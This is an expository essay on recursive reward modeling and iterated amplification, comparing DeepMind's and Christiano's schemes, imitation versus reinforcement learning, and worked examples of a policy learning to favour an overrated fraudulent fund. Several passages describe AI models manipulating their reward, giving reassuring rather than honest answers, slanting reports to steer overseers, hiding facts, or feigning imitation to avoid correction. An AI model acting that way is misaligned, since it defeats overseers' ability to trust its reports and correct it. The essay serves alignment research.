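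Leike and colleagues compare their main argument that recursive reward modeling could be safe to proof by induction, which shows that a statement is true for 1, and that whenever it is true for one number it is also true for the next. The user first trains an aligned agent, A1, without help. If an aligned A(k−1) always allows the user to train an aligned A(k), then every agent in the sequence is aligned. Leike and colleagues say that this argument needs reward modeling to produce aligned agents and accumulated errors to stay within a bound.

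The formula shows why the bound is necessary. With a = 0.5, the error is at most 4% in every round. It starts at 2%, and if it is at most 4% in one round, then in the next it is at most 2% plus half of 4%, which is again 4%. With a = 1.2, no limit holds in every round, because an error at the limit in one round leads to a larger error in the next. It isn't enough for each agent to be "nearly as aligned as the last", since many small losses can add up to a large one.

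### A plan and its worst weakness

Leike and colleagues also use an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to estimate which tasks the method could handle. They credit the analogy to Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who used it earlier in 2018 when proposing that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

Suppose a salesperson wants to visit 20 towns once each and return home, but only some pairs of towns have a road between them. There may be about 60 quadrillion possible round trips, and every known method of finding one that works can take extremely long in the worst case. But anyone can check a proposed trip by looking for its 20 roads on a map. The problem has the form ∃x φ(x), meaning that φ(x) is true for some x. Here x is a trip and φ(x) means that the trip works. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes x and the user checks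 φ(x).

Many tasks are hard to check because the user has to rule out every possible problem. Leike gave an example of such a task when answering a question on the forum LessWrong, where Vika (2018) had announced the paper in *New safety research agenda*. In the example, agent A2 proposes a plan x, and agent A1 proposes the largest weakness y that it can find in the plan. The user decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then uses that to judge the plan.

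Suppose A2 plans an outdoor concert. The plan might fail because of rain, traffic, noise or many other things, and the user doesn't have time to think of them all. A1's critique is that the only road to the site is too narrow for an ambulance to get past the crowd. The user can check this one claim and, if it is right, reject the plan. If even the worst weakness turns out to be minor, the user can accept the plan without checking the others.

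The question is now whether ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) is true, meaning that some plan x passes whatever weakness y anyone raises. The quantifiers ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for all". A2 wins if the plan passes and A1 wins if it fails, so A2 should learn to make sound plans and A1 should learn to find real weaknesses. More agents add more quantifiers, which alternate between ∃ and ∀. For instance, if A1's claim about the road were too hard to check, the user could train a simpler agent to look for the largest weakness in that claim.

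Leike and colleagues draw two lessons from the analogy. First, most computer scientists believe that solving some problems, such as the traveling salesperson problem, is fundamentally harder than checking a solution, which supports the assumption that evaluation is often easier. Second, almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

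The second lesson seems too optimistic. The analogy assumes that A2 finds the best plan and A1 the worst weakness, but trained agents will often find neither. In the discussion under Vika's post, Christiano called the analogy loose for this reason. If A1 misses the narrow road and points out the noise instead, the user will approve a dangerous plan. The user also has to judge each weakness correctly, and A1 may learn to raise points that sound more serious than they are. Leike noted that real judgments don't have to be a simple pass or fail. The analogy is useful for explaining why a critic can help a user who couldn't have found the problem alone, but it gives very little evidence about how good a critic we can train.

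### One agent and one user

The paper sets out research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can work for much harder tasks. Leike and colleagues say that success is not guaranteed and warn readers not to treat the paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. A year later, Leike still described the recursive part as "only in the idea stage".

Recursive reward modeling was also hard to test. A good test task has to be too difficult for people to judge alone but easy enough for existing systems to learn, and few such tasks existed in 2019. Leike considered having an amateur train a chess-playing agent, with helpers that color the squares under threat to make checkmate easier to recognize, but he expected to learn little from this that simpler experiments couldn't show. He also thought the method was probably a poor fit for subjects such as moral philosophy.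 A user could check whether a book on ethics was new and interesting, but Leike didn't know how anyone would check whether it had changed their values for the better.

The paper is about aligning one agent with one user. It leaves aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, when an agent should disobey, and whether the user is a safe judge. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the last question in the discussion on LessWrong. He argued that we only know that people judge sensibly in a fairly narrow range of situations, and that a very capable AI system could quickly change the user's surroundings in pursuit of its reward. The user might then approve of things they would have rejected before, and the reward model would learn from that approval.

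Leike agreed that this was an important problem. He said the people involved have to be aligned themselves, or at least notice when their judgment is unreliable and ask for help or defer to some other process. DeepMind was thinking about the problem, but he considered it outside the scope of the paper, which focused on what he believed was the hardest technical part of alignment.

Wei Dai didn't think the two problems could be separated so easily. He gave the example of a user whose preferences make sense in familiar situations and are partly random everywhere else. An agent that maximizes those preferences might end up in a situation where they are random. By a simple definition it would still be aligned with the user, but most people wouldn't want to call it aligned. This is a strong objection to recursive reward modeling in particular, because the user's judgments train every agent in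 the sequence, and the later agents are the most likely to create unfamiliar situations. Wei Dai thought it could still be reasonable to start with the easier problem of a user who is a safe judge, as long as researchers made clear that solving it would leave the harder one open.

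## Whether recursive reward modeling is an instance of iterated amplification

Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, but it wasn't obvious in 2018 what this meant. In the comments on Vika's announcement of the paper, Wei Dai asked whether DeepMind's agenda was just a subset of Paul Christiano's. He linked to an earlier post in which, he said, Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that Christiano's approach might get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no separate approach. Another reader replied that DeepMind's blog post mentioned iterated amplification, which Dai knew, but he still couldn't see what was new.

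Christiano had outlined a very similar scheme by March 2017. A person, H, makes judgments that provide the reward for training an agent, A, which is less capable than H but much faster. H then gets an hour to think about each decision and can consult A thousands of times in that hour. This slow but more capable combination provides the reward for training a better agent, and the cycle repeats.

DeepMind's procedure has the same outline, with the user in place of H. The main difference is that Christiano's A is a general helper, whereas DeepMind's A1 is trained specifically to help evaluate A2's work. Leike and colleagues say they build on previous work and add much more detail about the likely problems and how to deal with them.

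Leike told Dai that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing recursive reward modeling, his team had understood amplification as something quite different, which their paper calls "imitating expert reasoning". In that approach, a model learns to split up a question as an expert would, as in the pineapples in Denmark example. Leike had since come to see amplification as a broad framework for training systems with a person in the loop. He counted his team's method, debate and even AlphaGo as instances, and said it wasn't obvious to him what didn't count.

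This complaint was fair because we learn very little by calling recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification if nearly every training method is one.

### Christiano's two-part definition

Christiano replied that iterated amplification is a very general framework for algorithms with two parts:

- an amplification procedure, which increases an agent's capability
- a distillation procedure, which uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent

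The output of each part becomes the input of the other. The process must either start from an agent that is already aligned or use an amplification procedure that works with any initial agent.

The definition of iterated amplification doesn't mention imitation. Christiano usually had in mind semi-supervised reinforcement learning for the distillation step, in which the learner gets a reward for only some of its attempts. Amplification doesn't have to split a task into pieces either, though he considered this the main candidate. The process doesn't even have to start from a person, and Christiano thought developers might well start from a simple core of reasoning that accepts correction instead.

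Some methods still fall outside the definition. The simulated backflip of 2017 involved no amplification, because the person judged the last pair of clips with no more help than the first. A system that splits every question among copies of a model but never trains on the combined answers involves no distillation. Leike had also counted factored cognition, the practice of breaking sophisticated reasoning into small tasks, as an instance of iterated amplification. Christiano similarly argued that it could be used for amplification but isn't the whole scheme.

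Debate is harder to classify. Two copies of a system take turns making short statements about a question, and a person picks the copy that made the most true and useful statements. Christiano said that this doesn't fit his definition at first sight. He didn't explain why, but presumably it's because debate has no separate step that turns the trained system into a stronger expert for the next round. Still, recursive reward modeling can look much like debate, for example when A2 proposes a plan and A1 looks for its largest weakness. Leike pointed out the similarity, but said that his method involves the person more closely and isn't limited to text.

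AlphaGo Zero is an instance of iterated amplification, with its search as the amplification step. Its training reflects no human intentions beyond the rules of Go. Calling a system an instance of iterated amplification therefore describes how its training is organized and doesn't imply that the system is aligned with anyone.

Christiano said recursive reward modeling fits the iterated amplification framework too, and that as far as he understood, DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. He expected many future training methods to take this form even if nobody read his work. He had meant iterated amplification as a tool for analysis, not a claim to priority, and he hoped the concept hadn't made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that fit it.

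### How the parts correspond

The table compares OpenAI's 2018 experiments with recursive reward modeling.

| Part of the scheme | OpenAI's experiments | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An untrained main model, which can't yet help | A1, which the user trains alone on a task that is simple enough to judge |
| Amplified overseer | The script, or its learned stand-in, with copies of the main model | The user with help from A(k−1) |
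| Distillation signal | The overseer's answer, which the main model learns to reproduce | A score from a reward model that predicts the user's assisted judgments |
| Passed to the next round | A main model that gives better replies to subquestions | A(k), which helps the user evaluate A(k+1) |

The two starting points match the two options in Christiano's definition. OpenAI began with an arbitrary model, and the script could answer the smallest questions without the model. DeepMind's sequence begins with an agent that should be aligned because the user can judge all of its work directly.

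Both schemes also train a model to stand in for the overseer. The human predictor in OpenAI's experiments replaced only the person and still used copies of the main model for every question, whereas the reward model in DeepMind's proposal replaces both the user and the assistant. If the assistant gets better at spotting plot holes, the reward model's scores don't improve until the user has made new judgments with the assistant's help and the reward model has trained on them.

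### One model at successive times

Hubinger showed the correspondence by redrawing DeepMind's diagram. The original has circles of three sizes, each containing a user and an agent. The agent in a smaller circle helps the user in the next larger one.

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with access to a model M. He calls the agent in the smallest circle M0. The user in the medium circle, who has M0's help, is Amp(M0) and trains M1. In the largest circle, Amp(M1) trains M2. Recursive reward modeling trains each new model to maximize a reward learned from the amplified person. Imitative amplification follows the same sequence but trains each new model to imitate that person.

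Hubinger calls the two diagrams equivalent if all the agents are one agent at different times. DeepMind's recursive reward modeling proposal allows this, but he notes that it also allows the agents to be completely different models, so his diagram covers only some versions of the proposal.

Using separate agents for different tasks makes the sequence harder to continue. In OpenAI's experiments, the main model answered questions about a puzzle in every round, so a better version could immediately replace the previous one. In DeepMind's example, A1 reports on novels and A2 writes them. A2 can help the user judge a third agent only if that agent's work calls for a novelist.

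Somebody therefore has to plan the sequence backward from the final task, which is the only one the user originally wanted done. If A3 is to write research papers, A2 should review papers, and A1 might check individual calculations for the user who is training A2.

A single model that follows instructions avoids this problem, because "summarize this plot" and "write a novel" are two requests to the same model, much like two questions in OpenAI's scheme. But the model has to be good at both tasks. Hubinger says that whether this version is practical depends on how well reward modeling can train one general model for many poorly defined tasks.

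In 2017, Christiano considered both training a sequence of agents and training a single agent. Training ten agents would take ten times as much computation as training one if each needed the same amount. But if each agent takes only a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier agents together add just 25% to the training time of the last. He thought a single agent would probably be more practical, though harder to analyze.

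His definition covers both versions, because it only requires each round's agent to help make the next overseer more capable. The two diagrams describe exactly the same procedure only if Hubinger's condition holds, but a sequence of separate agents can still be iterated amplification.

### Splitting the evaluation instead of the task

One reader of Vika's post had trouble seeing how recursive reward modeling would split up a task. In his example, an agent adding 1, 2, 3 and 4 could ask for 1 + 2, then 3 + 4, and then the sum of the two results. Leike replied that this sounded like imitating expert reasoning. In his method, the user splits up only the evaluation of the agent's work, so the agent doesn't have to split up its task.

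For this sum, the agent could use any method to get 10. An assistant might then check the answer by adding the numbers in a different order, and the user would use the result to decide on the reward. Four small numbers don't need this check, but the difference between imitation and recursive reward modeling matters for a novel. With recursive reward modeling, the user and the assistants only have to judge a novel, whereas imitation would require them to write one together for the model to copy.

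This seems to conflict with Christiano's definition, which calls for a strong expert. A user with four reports on a manuscript may judge it very well and still be unable to write a decent chapter. The reports help with judging, but they don't obviously make the user a stronger expert at writing.

But a good judge can, in principle, produce good work by searching for it. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the current agent's novel drafts is good. The user and the assistant could read 1,000 drafts and keep the best. Together with the agent, they would form a slow system that produces good novels, and distillation would train a fast agent to do the same. If only one draft in a trillion were good, nobody could search this way, so the comparison with iterated amplification becomes unrealistic for hard tasks. Reinforcement learning makes the search practical by improving the drafts as it goes.

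It therefore seems reasonable to count the assisted user as an amplified overseer, though in a narrower sense, because the user gets help with evaluation rather than with the whole task. An amplified user in DeepMind's scheme may only be able to recognize a good answer, whereas an amplified overseer in OpenAI's scheme can always show the model what one looks like.

The user also doesn't need to see how the agent arrived at its work. Leike and colleagues say users can choose to give feedback on the agent's reasoning, but this could be difficult if the policy is hard to interpret. They say imitating expert reasoning aims for better interpretability and more trust than recursive reward modeling. However, imitation may not be economically competitive, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is and whether evaluation is easier than doing the task.

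Christiano's definition doesn't require visible reasoning either. OpenAI's finished model also answered in a single step, without showing any subquestions. The two schemes leave different records of training. In OpenAI's, a researcher could look up the subquestions and replies that produced any of the overseer's answers. In DeepMind's, a researcher could look up the reports that led the user to prefer one novel, but those would explain only the user's choice, not why the agent wrote the book as it did.

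### Three conditions for an aligned result

Christiano gave three reasons to hope that iterated amplification would produce an aligned agent:

- Amplification preserves alignment, or a similar property such as willingness to accept correction.
- Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the expert is "smart enough" relative to the agent it is training.
- Amplification produces experts that are smart enough.

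Christiano called these conditions hopes, not results. They also make DeepMind's argument by induction more precise. The argument assumes that reward modeling produces aligned agents, and the conditions make explicit that this depends on who provides the feedback and how capable the agent is.

Recursive reward modeling has some advantage in preserving alignment during amplification. With one layer of assistants, a person reads a few reports and makes the final decision. This leaves much less room for confusion than a tree in which thousands of copies pass messages to each other. The advantage shrinks as the sequence gets longer, because the user leaves more of the details to agents. An aligned assistant also isn't enough if the user asks it the wrong questions, as in the example of the copied novel.

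The condition on distillation is harder to meet with reward modeling than with imitation. A model that imitates an overseer learns from answers the overseer was able to give. Hubinger notes that the model could still become more capable than the overseer, for instance by finding a much more compact way to compute the same answers, but training does not push it to give answers beyond the overseer's ability. Reinforcement learning rewards A(k) for anything that scores well, including work that neither the user nor A(k−1) could have produced. This is the method's main attraction, since people want chip designs that are better than their own, but it also means the overseer may have to judge work by an agent that understands the task much better than the overseer does.

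This makes the last condition, that amplification produces a smart enough overseer, especially important. A(k−1) may be less capable than A(k) because it trains on a simpler task. It can still help if evaluating the work is easier than doing it, and the user can spend much longer judging the work than the agent spent doing it. These are good reasons to expect some help from A(k−1), but they don't show that the help is sufficient.

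### Whether the overseer knows what the agent knows

A capable overseer can still lack a fact that the agent learned in training. Suppose A2 writes payment software and practices on a test server that never sends two payments at the same moment. A2 learns that it can leave out the code for handling simultaneous payments, because its programs run faster without it and still pass every test. A1, which has never used the server, correctly reports that the program is short and clear and passes all the tests. The user approves the program, and A2 learns to leave out the same code next time.

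A1 lacked A2's experience with the server, and nobody thought to ask about simultaneous payments. Neither A1 nor the user was careless, and A1 might even be better than A2 at reading code.

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described a way to narrow this gap. One neural network acts as both a planner, which proposes actions, and a supervisor, which answers questions about what those actions would do. A person questions the supervisor and uses the answers to score the planner's proposals. The person also asks further questions to judge whether the supervisor's answers are accurate, and these judgments provide the supervisor's training signal.

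The planner and the supervisor draw on the same data. If the planner uses a calculator, for example, the supervisor also gets the result. Christiano noted that Leike's plan differed on this point. Training shapes the network's internals for both jobs at once, so anything the network learns about the test server while writing software may be available when the person asks what could go wrong.

Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the beliefs implicit in the planner's choices, but he didn't expect it to predict every consequence. He argued that training could always settle on a supervisor that reports those beliefs, and would settle on a different one only if that one scored even better on the training signal.

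Alfour doubted that the supervisor would keep up with the planner. He imagined a supervisor that can evaluate plans up to a day ahead and a planner that then learns to plan years ahead. The planner proposes something that goes wrong much later, and the supervisor and the person approve it. Christiano asked how the planner could gain this ability without the supervisor gaining it too, since they share a network and its data. This is a good reply to the claim that planners will naturally surpass supervisors. But it doesn't guarantee that the network will use everything it has learned when it answers questions, and Christiano said his own work focused on cases where it doesn't.

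The payment example suggests how that could happen. If asked whether the program can handle two payments at once, the supervisor could answer no, which is what the network has learned, or it could give the reassuring answer that the program processes payments in order. A person who can't tell which answer is true may well prefer the second. Training would then favor the reassuring answer over the honest one, for the same reason that the chatbots in Wen and colleagues' experiments became better at convincing people without becoming more accurate. Sharing a network gives the supervisor access to what the planner has learned, but the person must still be able to reward the supervisor for using it honestly.

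A shared model also creates a problem that separate models partly avoid. Christiano warned in 2017 that an agent that helps define its own reward might manipulate that reward in a way that rewards further manipulation. In the payment example, the model writes a faulty program and then assures the person that it works. If the person believes this, training reinforces both the faulty program and the false assurance. A separate A1's reward doesn't depend on A2's score, and the user has had a chance to check A1 before relying on it.

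Christiano suggested that the person could sometimes judge without the model's help, or could get help from an older version of the model. Either precaution should make it harder for the model to manipulate its reward, but both bring back some of the original gap in knowledge. An older version may not yet have learned what the newest one knows about the test server, and an unaided person knows even less.

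Hubinger pictures M1 and M2 as one model at successive times. If M2 is only slightly more experienced, M1 should have learned nearly everything relevant to judging its work, but after months of additional training, M2 may have learned many things that M1 can't report. Developers could keep the steps small, but this would require more rounds of assisted feedback, and nobody knows in advance which small step will include an important discovery.

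### What carries over from one scheme to the other

DeepMind's recursive reward modeling is an instance of iterated amplification in the general sense, but it is not imitative amplification. Confusing the two can make recursive reward modeling look safer than anyone has shown it to be, because the safety argument from HCH, the idealized tree of people consulting each other, applies only to a model that imitates. A perfectly trained agent in recursive reward modeling would instead earn the highest score it could from an assisted user, perhaps with work that no person in the tree would have produced.

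Evidence for one method also doesn't automatically support the other. OpenAI's results on the five puzzles are mildly encouraging for any scheme with the same loop, but the experiments didn't test whether a policy could exploit a learned reward. A good experiment on whether people can split a large question into smaller ones would give only indirect evidence about DeepMind's method, where people split up the evaluation.

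Studies of assisted judgment should carry over better between the two schemes, because both depend on people noticing when an assistant is wrong and on mistakes not growing from round to round. Christiano hoped that work on iterated amplification in general would help researchers analyze recursive reward modeling, and he expected experience with recursive reward modeling to inform work on iterated amplification.

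He liked the framework mainly because it divides the problem of training an aligned AI into two problems that look easier. He expected almost all of the difficulty to lie in either amplification or distillation. Which one it is matters a great deal for Dai's question. If people with AI assistants can't become good enough overseers, DeepMind's method and OpenAI's will probably both fail, and having two teams work on them does little to reduce the risk. If distillation is the hard part, one might succeed where the other fails, because reward modeling and imitation can go wrong in different ways.

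A method that falls outside the definition of iterated amplification may still fail if iterated amplification fails. For example, Christiano said that he and Geoffrey Irving, who led the work on debate, considered debate and iterated amplification nearly equivalent, in that probably either both will work or neither will.

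## What changes when imitation is replaced by reinforcement learning

Iterated amplification can use either imitation or reinforcement learning for distillation. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), William Saunders, posting as William_S, argued that with unlimited computation, using reinforcement learning doesn't change which tasks the scheme can perform or radically change how it performs them. But his claim depends on an unusual meaning of imitation.

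### Two updates that find the top-rated answer

Saunders considers a question Y, a set D of possible answers, and the current model, M1. The amplified overseer, M2, consists of many copies of M1 working together. M2 can rate any answer X by answering "How good is answer X to Y?" The goal is to find X*, the answer in D that M2 rates highest.

Suppose someone asks where to keep their savings for ten years, and there are only three possible answers: an index fund, a savings account, and a private fund that claims to pay 20% a year without risk. M2 rates the index fund 0.7 and the savings account 0.6. The private fund is a fraud, but M2 rates it 1.0 because its financial statements look excellent and M2 doesn't detect that they are forged.

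Saunders calls one way of training the model an imitation update:

1. M1 answers the question, and its answer becomes the best so far.
2. The system draws another answer from D and asks M2 to rate it. If M2 prefers the new answer, it becomes the best so far.
3. The system repeats step 2 a set number of times.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give the best answer found.

The alternative is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model samples an answer according to its current probabilities, M2 rates it, and training raises that answer's probability in proportion to the rating. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, only answers with above-average ratings tend to become more likely.

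Suppose the model starts by recommending the index fund 60% of the time, the savings account 39% and the fraudulent fund 1%. The average rating is then about 0.66, so at first the model learns to recommend the index fund more often and the savings account less often. It also learns to recommend the fraudulent fund more often, but slowly, because it rarely suggests it. Once the average rating passes 0.7, the index fund is below average too, and the model recommends the fraudulent fund more often and the other two less often.

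With perfect training and unlimited computation, the two updates converge on M2's top-rated answer, so in this example the model ends up recommending the fraudulent fund every time.

Saunders expected the two updates to differ in practice. The imitation update could be faster if the model starts from good human data, because it doesn't have to explore, and its results could be less surprising. REINFORCE could be faster if the human data is poor or if the model can't reproduce the human demonstrations exactly.

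### Searching for the best answer is not imitation

Wei Dai didn't see why imitation should involve looking for the top-rated answer. M2 might consider only a few answers, perhaps for safety, and so give an answer other than the one it would rate highest. A model that imitates M2 should then give that same answer.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed and said both of Saunders's updates were reinforcement learning. The supposed imitation update combines random search with ordinary training, and it would work the same way in a video game if the game's score replaced M2's ratings. For imitation, Shah suggested having M2 answer many questions and training the model on the question-answer pairs. OpenAI did essentially this with its five puzzles.

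Shah's version gives a different result in the savings example. Suppose M2, when asked directly, recommends the index fund 60% of the time, the savings account 39% and the fraudulent fund 1%. M2 would rate the fraudulent fund highest if it were presented as an option, but rarely proposes it. A perfect imitator would therefore recommend the fraudulent fund 1% of the time, rather than every time.

Saunders replied that he meant a human demonstrator who could do anything, including searching through all possible answers for the one with the highest rating. A perfect imitator of that person would also recommend the fraudulent fund every time. Developers could tell the person to search only a little, but Saunders thought this might make the system less capable, and somebody would still have to work out how to limit the search safely.

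Dai and Shah were right about what researchers normally mean by imitation. But Saunders's reply points to a real weakness, because imitating someone who searches for top-rated answers carries much the same risk as searching for them directly.

Christiano confirmed in the same discussion that he usually intended reinforcement learning for distillation. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning can be used to imitate. For example, developers can infer a reward from the overseer's behavior and train a model to maximize it. An even simpler reward would be 1 for matching the overseer's answer and 0 otherwise. A model that maximized this reward would always recommend the index fund, the overseer's most common answer. Safety therefore depends mostly on what the reward measures, not on whether the training algorithm counts as reinforcement learning.

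### Three signals from the same overseer

Suppose an agent manages somebody's savings for a year and makes one decision a month. An amplified overseer could train it in three ways:

- In imitative amplification, the agent learns to make the decision that the overseer would make.
- In *approval-based amplification*, the agent learns to make the decision that the overseer rates highest that month.
- In recursive reward modeling, the agent can learn to earn the highest total reward over the whole year, using a reward model trained on the overseer's judgments.

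The second and third differ when a decision has delayed effects. Suppose the savings are in a pension plan with high fees, and leaving the plan means paying a penalty in January. Leaving would score 0.3 in January and 0.9 in each of the other 11 months, for a total of 10.2. Staying would score 0.6 a month, for a total of 7.2. An agent that maximizes the total learns to leave, while one that maximizes each month's rating stays unless the overseer, in January, foresees the later benefit and therefore rates leaving higher.

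In *myopic* reinforcement learning, the agent only maximizes its reward for the current step. Leike and colleagues describe this as a drawback because the user has to work out which actions lead to good results later, which limits how inventive the agent can be. The user also becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm. The method may still be good enough for tasks where people can easily tell which steps help, and Leike and colleagues suggest using it as a building block in iterated amplification.

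However, myopic training removes an incentive to cheat. Suppose the agent could move its January losses to an account that the year-end report leaves out. This would raise December's score but not January's. An agent trained on the year's total would have a reason to do it, whereas myopic training gives January's decision no credit for December's score. Leike and colleagues thought that myopic agents might be less prone to some kinds of unwanted behavior because these bring a reward only after several steps. Researchers later tested this idea with a method called MONA.

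The difference between one output and a whole episode isn't always clear. Shah asked why approval-based training needs reinforcement learning, since the overseer rates each answer immediately. Christiano replied that a model still writes its answer one word at a time. Shah suggested treating each word as an action and giving the model the overseer's rating as a reward only once the answer is complete. If developers treat a 300-page report as a single answer, the model can be rewarded for a misleading definition on page 5 that makes the conclusion on page 290 more convincing. Developers who want the benefits of myopic training therefore have to keep each output short enough for the overseer to judge properly.

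### What perfect training would produce

Hubinger asks what each kind of training would produce in the limit. Imitative amplification would produce HCH, the idealized tree of people consulting each other.

Approval-based amplification produces a tree in which people and models alternate. The newest model maximizes the approval of a person who consults an older model, which in turn maximizes the approval of a person who consults a still older one, and so on. This differs from the natural guess that the model would give whatever answer HCH rates highest, because the overseer also relies on a model that has learned to win approval.

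Recursive reward modeling produces a similar tree, except that each model maximizes a reward learned from the person and the older model. Hubinger says we don't know exactly what even one round of perfect reward modeling would produce, and he calls the alignment of the whole tree "a very open question".

The safety argument for HCH relies on people writing all the answers, so it doesn't apply to these trees, where models write the answers and people judge them. Even if everyone in the tree is honest and careful, the model could still recommend the fraudulent fund. The model could come up with the fund itself, and the fund's forged accounts would only have to fool the people judging the answer.

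Maximizing ratings with reinforcement learning therefore demands much more of the overseer than imitation, which only requires the overseer to give good answers itself. The overseer now has to avoid overrating any answer the policy might find.

The model that helps the overseer may also mislead the overseer. Hubinger points out that approval-based amplification directly rewards a model for fooling people, which could make it more likely to hide facts from them or make its internal workings harder to inspect. In recursive reward modeling, a model might have a goal for the tree's final answer as well as for its own task. A model that checks a fund's accounts, for example, might slant its report to influence the final recommendation. Hubinger worries that several such models could compete for control of the tree.

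He also mentions a way approval-based training could improve oversight. The model learns to provide information that people find helpful, so a person who consults it may be better at spotting a bad answer. This is an advantage if people can tell useful information from information that only sounds useful.

One version of approval-based amplification leads back to HCH. The person decides what they would have answered before seeing the model's answer, then rates the model's answer by how close it is to their own. But they still have to read the model's answer to compare the two, and a persuasive answer might seem closer than it is. The person also can't reward an answer for being better than their own.

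In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes draws on a related distinction by Abram Demski, between an agent that tries to get a high evaluation from a person later and an agent that chooses plans by the person's current judgment. The first agent has a reason to brainwash the person, but the second doesn't, because the person hasn't been brainwashed yet and would object to that plan.

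This only works if somebody evaluates the plan before the agent acts on it. Byrnes estimates that an advanced AI system would need billions or trillions of such evaluations, so a learned model would have to replace the person, and its judgments might differ from theirs. The model would also have difficulty evaluating plans involving scientific ideas the person has never heard of. Byrnes thinks approval-directed agents may have some merit, but doubts that iterated amplification can solve these problems.

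### How a rare mistake becomes common

A simple formula shows how much damage one overrated answer can do. Let p0(x) be the probability that a perfect imitator of the overseer gives answer x, and let r(x) be the overseer's rating of that answer. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the imitator then leads to the policy

p(x) ∝ p0(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the right-hand side so that it adds up to 1 over all answers. This policy maximizes the average rating minus β times its drift from the imitator. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p(x)/p0(x)) over the policy's own answers. Lowering β allows the policy to move further from the imitator to get higher ratings.

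With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.60 × e^7 ≈ 658 for the index fund, 0.39 × e^6 ≈ 157 for the savings account, and 0.01 × e^10 ≈ 220 for the fraudulent fund. The fraudulent fund makes up about 21% of the total.

The table also gives the average rating and average true value of the policy's answers. For the true values, we assume that the overseer is right about the index fund and the savings account, but that the fraudulent fund is worth nothing.

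| Policy | Index fund | Savings account | Fraudulent fund | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| β = 0.2 | 68% | 27% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.1 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.05 | 13% | 1% | 86% | 0.96 | 0.10 |

A developer who looked only at the ratings would think that the policy was getting better and better.

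The change is so fast because the rating appears in an exponent. The imitator recommends the index fund 60 times as often as the fraudulent fund. The fraudulent fund's rating is 0.3 higher, which multiplies its odds against the index fund by e^3, or about 20, when β = 0.1. When β = 0.05, it multiplies them by e^6, or about 400, which more than offsets the imitator's factor of 60.

Making the bad answer rarer helps less than we might hope. If the imitator recommended the fraudulent fund only once in a million answers, reinforcement learning at β = 0.02 would still raise that to about 84% of answers. These numbers are made up, and a real policy may never find an answer that rare. But policies have exploited learned rewards in experiments, and longer training gives a policy more chances to find such answers.

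### What it costs to keep bad answers out

The simplest protection is a larger β. At β = 0.2, the policy recommends the fraudulent fund only 5% of the time, but its average rating is barely higher than the imitator's. The penalty also applies equally to good new ideas and frauds, so if the 20% fund were genuine, the policy would still rarely recommend it.

Hubinger considers training a system with imitation and reinforcement learning together. Developers could allow the system to move only a fixed distance from HCH in pursuit of reward. Whether this is safe depends on how they measure distance and whether HCH remains safe when its answers change slightly. For example, changing "5 milligrams" to "5 grams" in a drug instruction alters one word but makes the dose a thousand times larger. Developers could also gradually reduce the weight on reward until only imitation remains. In the limit, the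 system would again approach HCH and the same safety argument would apply, but reinforcement learning could no longer take the system beyond what HCH can do.

A limit on drift also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose developers train at β = 0.1, treat the resulting policy as the new p0, and train at β = 0.1 again. If the ratings haven't changed, the formula gives the same policy as one round at β = 0.05, which recommends the fraudulent fund 86% of the time. Two rounds that each look acceptable can therefore do much more damage together. Saunders warned more generally that a series of updates could make the system behave very differently from the original human demonstrators. A better overseer in the second round might spot the forged accounts, but developers would be relying on that.

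Dai suggested *quantilization* as an alternative to maximization. Instead of always giving the highest-rated answer, the system ranks the imitator's answers by rating and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.5, the top half contains the fraudulent fund's 1% and 49 of the index fund's 60 percentage points, so the system recommends the fraudulent fund 2% of the time. With q = 0.1, this rises to 10%. Quantilization can make a bad answer at most 1/q times as likely as under imitation.

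This guarantee is useful for modest improvements but weak for large ones. If the imitator produces a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, the system needs a q of about one in a million to give that answer reliably. The guarantee then allows a bad answer to become up to a million times as likely as it was under the imitator.

One of two ways Saunders discussed to make the overseer harder to fool is to check each new answer more carefully than the last. If the overseer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fooled by each answer, it has about a 63% chance of being fooled at least once in 10,000 answers. If its chance of being fooled by answer number n is instead 1 in 100n², the total risk stays below 2% however many answers it checks. But by the thousandth answer, the chance must be only 1 in 100 million, which could require an enormous amount of checking. The proposal also assumes that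 the overseer will always reject a deceptive answer if given enough computation, with some finite amount sufficing for each answer. If the overseer lacks a crucial fact, it might accept a deceptive answer however long it analyzes the same evidence.

The other approach is to reject many answers that are probably good, to avoid accepting a bad one. This would be sensible for savings, since a person loses little by missing a few good funds, but research would lose much more, because its most valuable answers are often unfamiliar. Leike and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. A system that rejected every move its overseer found strange would never have played it. Saunders said both approaches were still hopes that somebody would have to work out and demonstrate.

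### Where imitation falls short

Imitation has a clearer safety argument than reinforcement learning, but it isn't obviously safe either. Some researchers think a sufficiently advanced model trained to imitate people could still cause human extinction, for example by learning a different goal and imitating people only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six such arguments in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and argue that each is wrong. Even if they are right, developers have to make imitation useful enough that people don't abandon it for something riskier.

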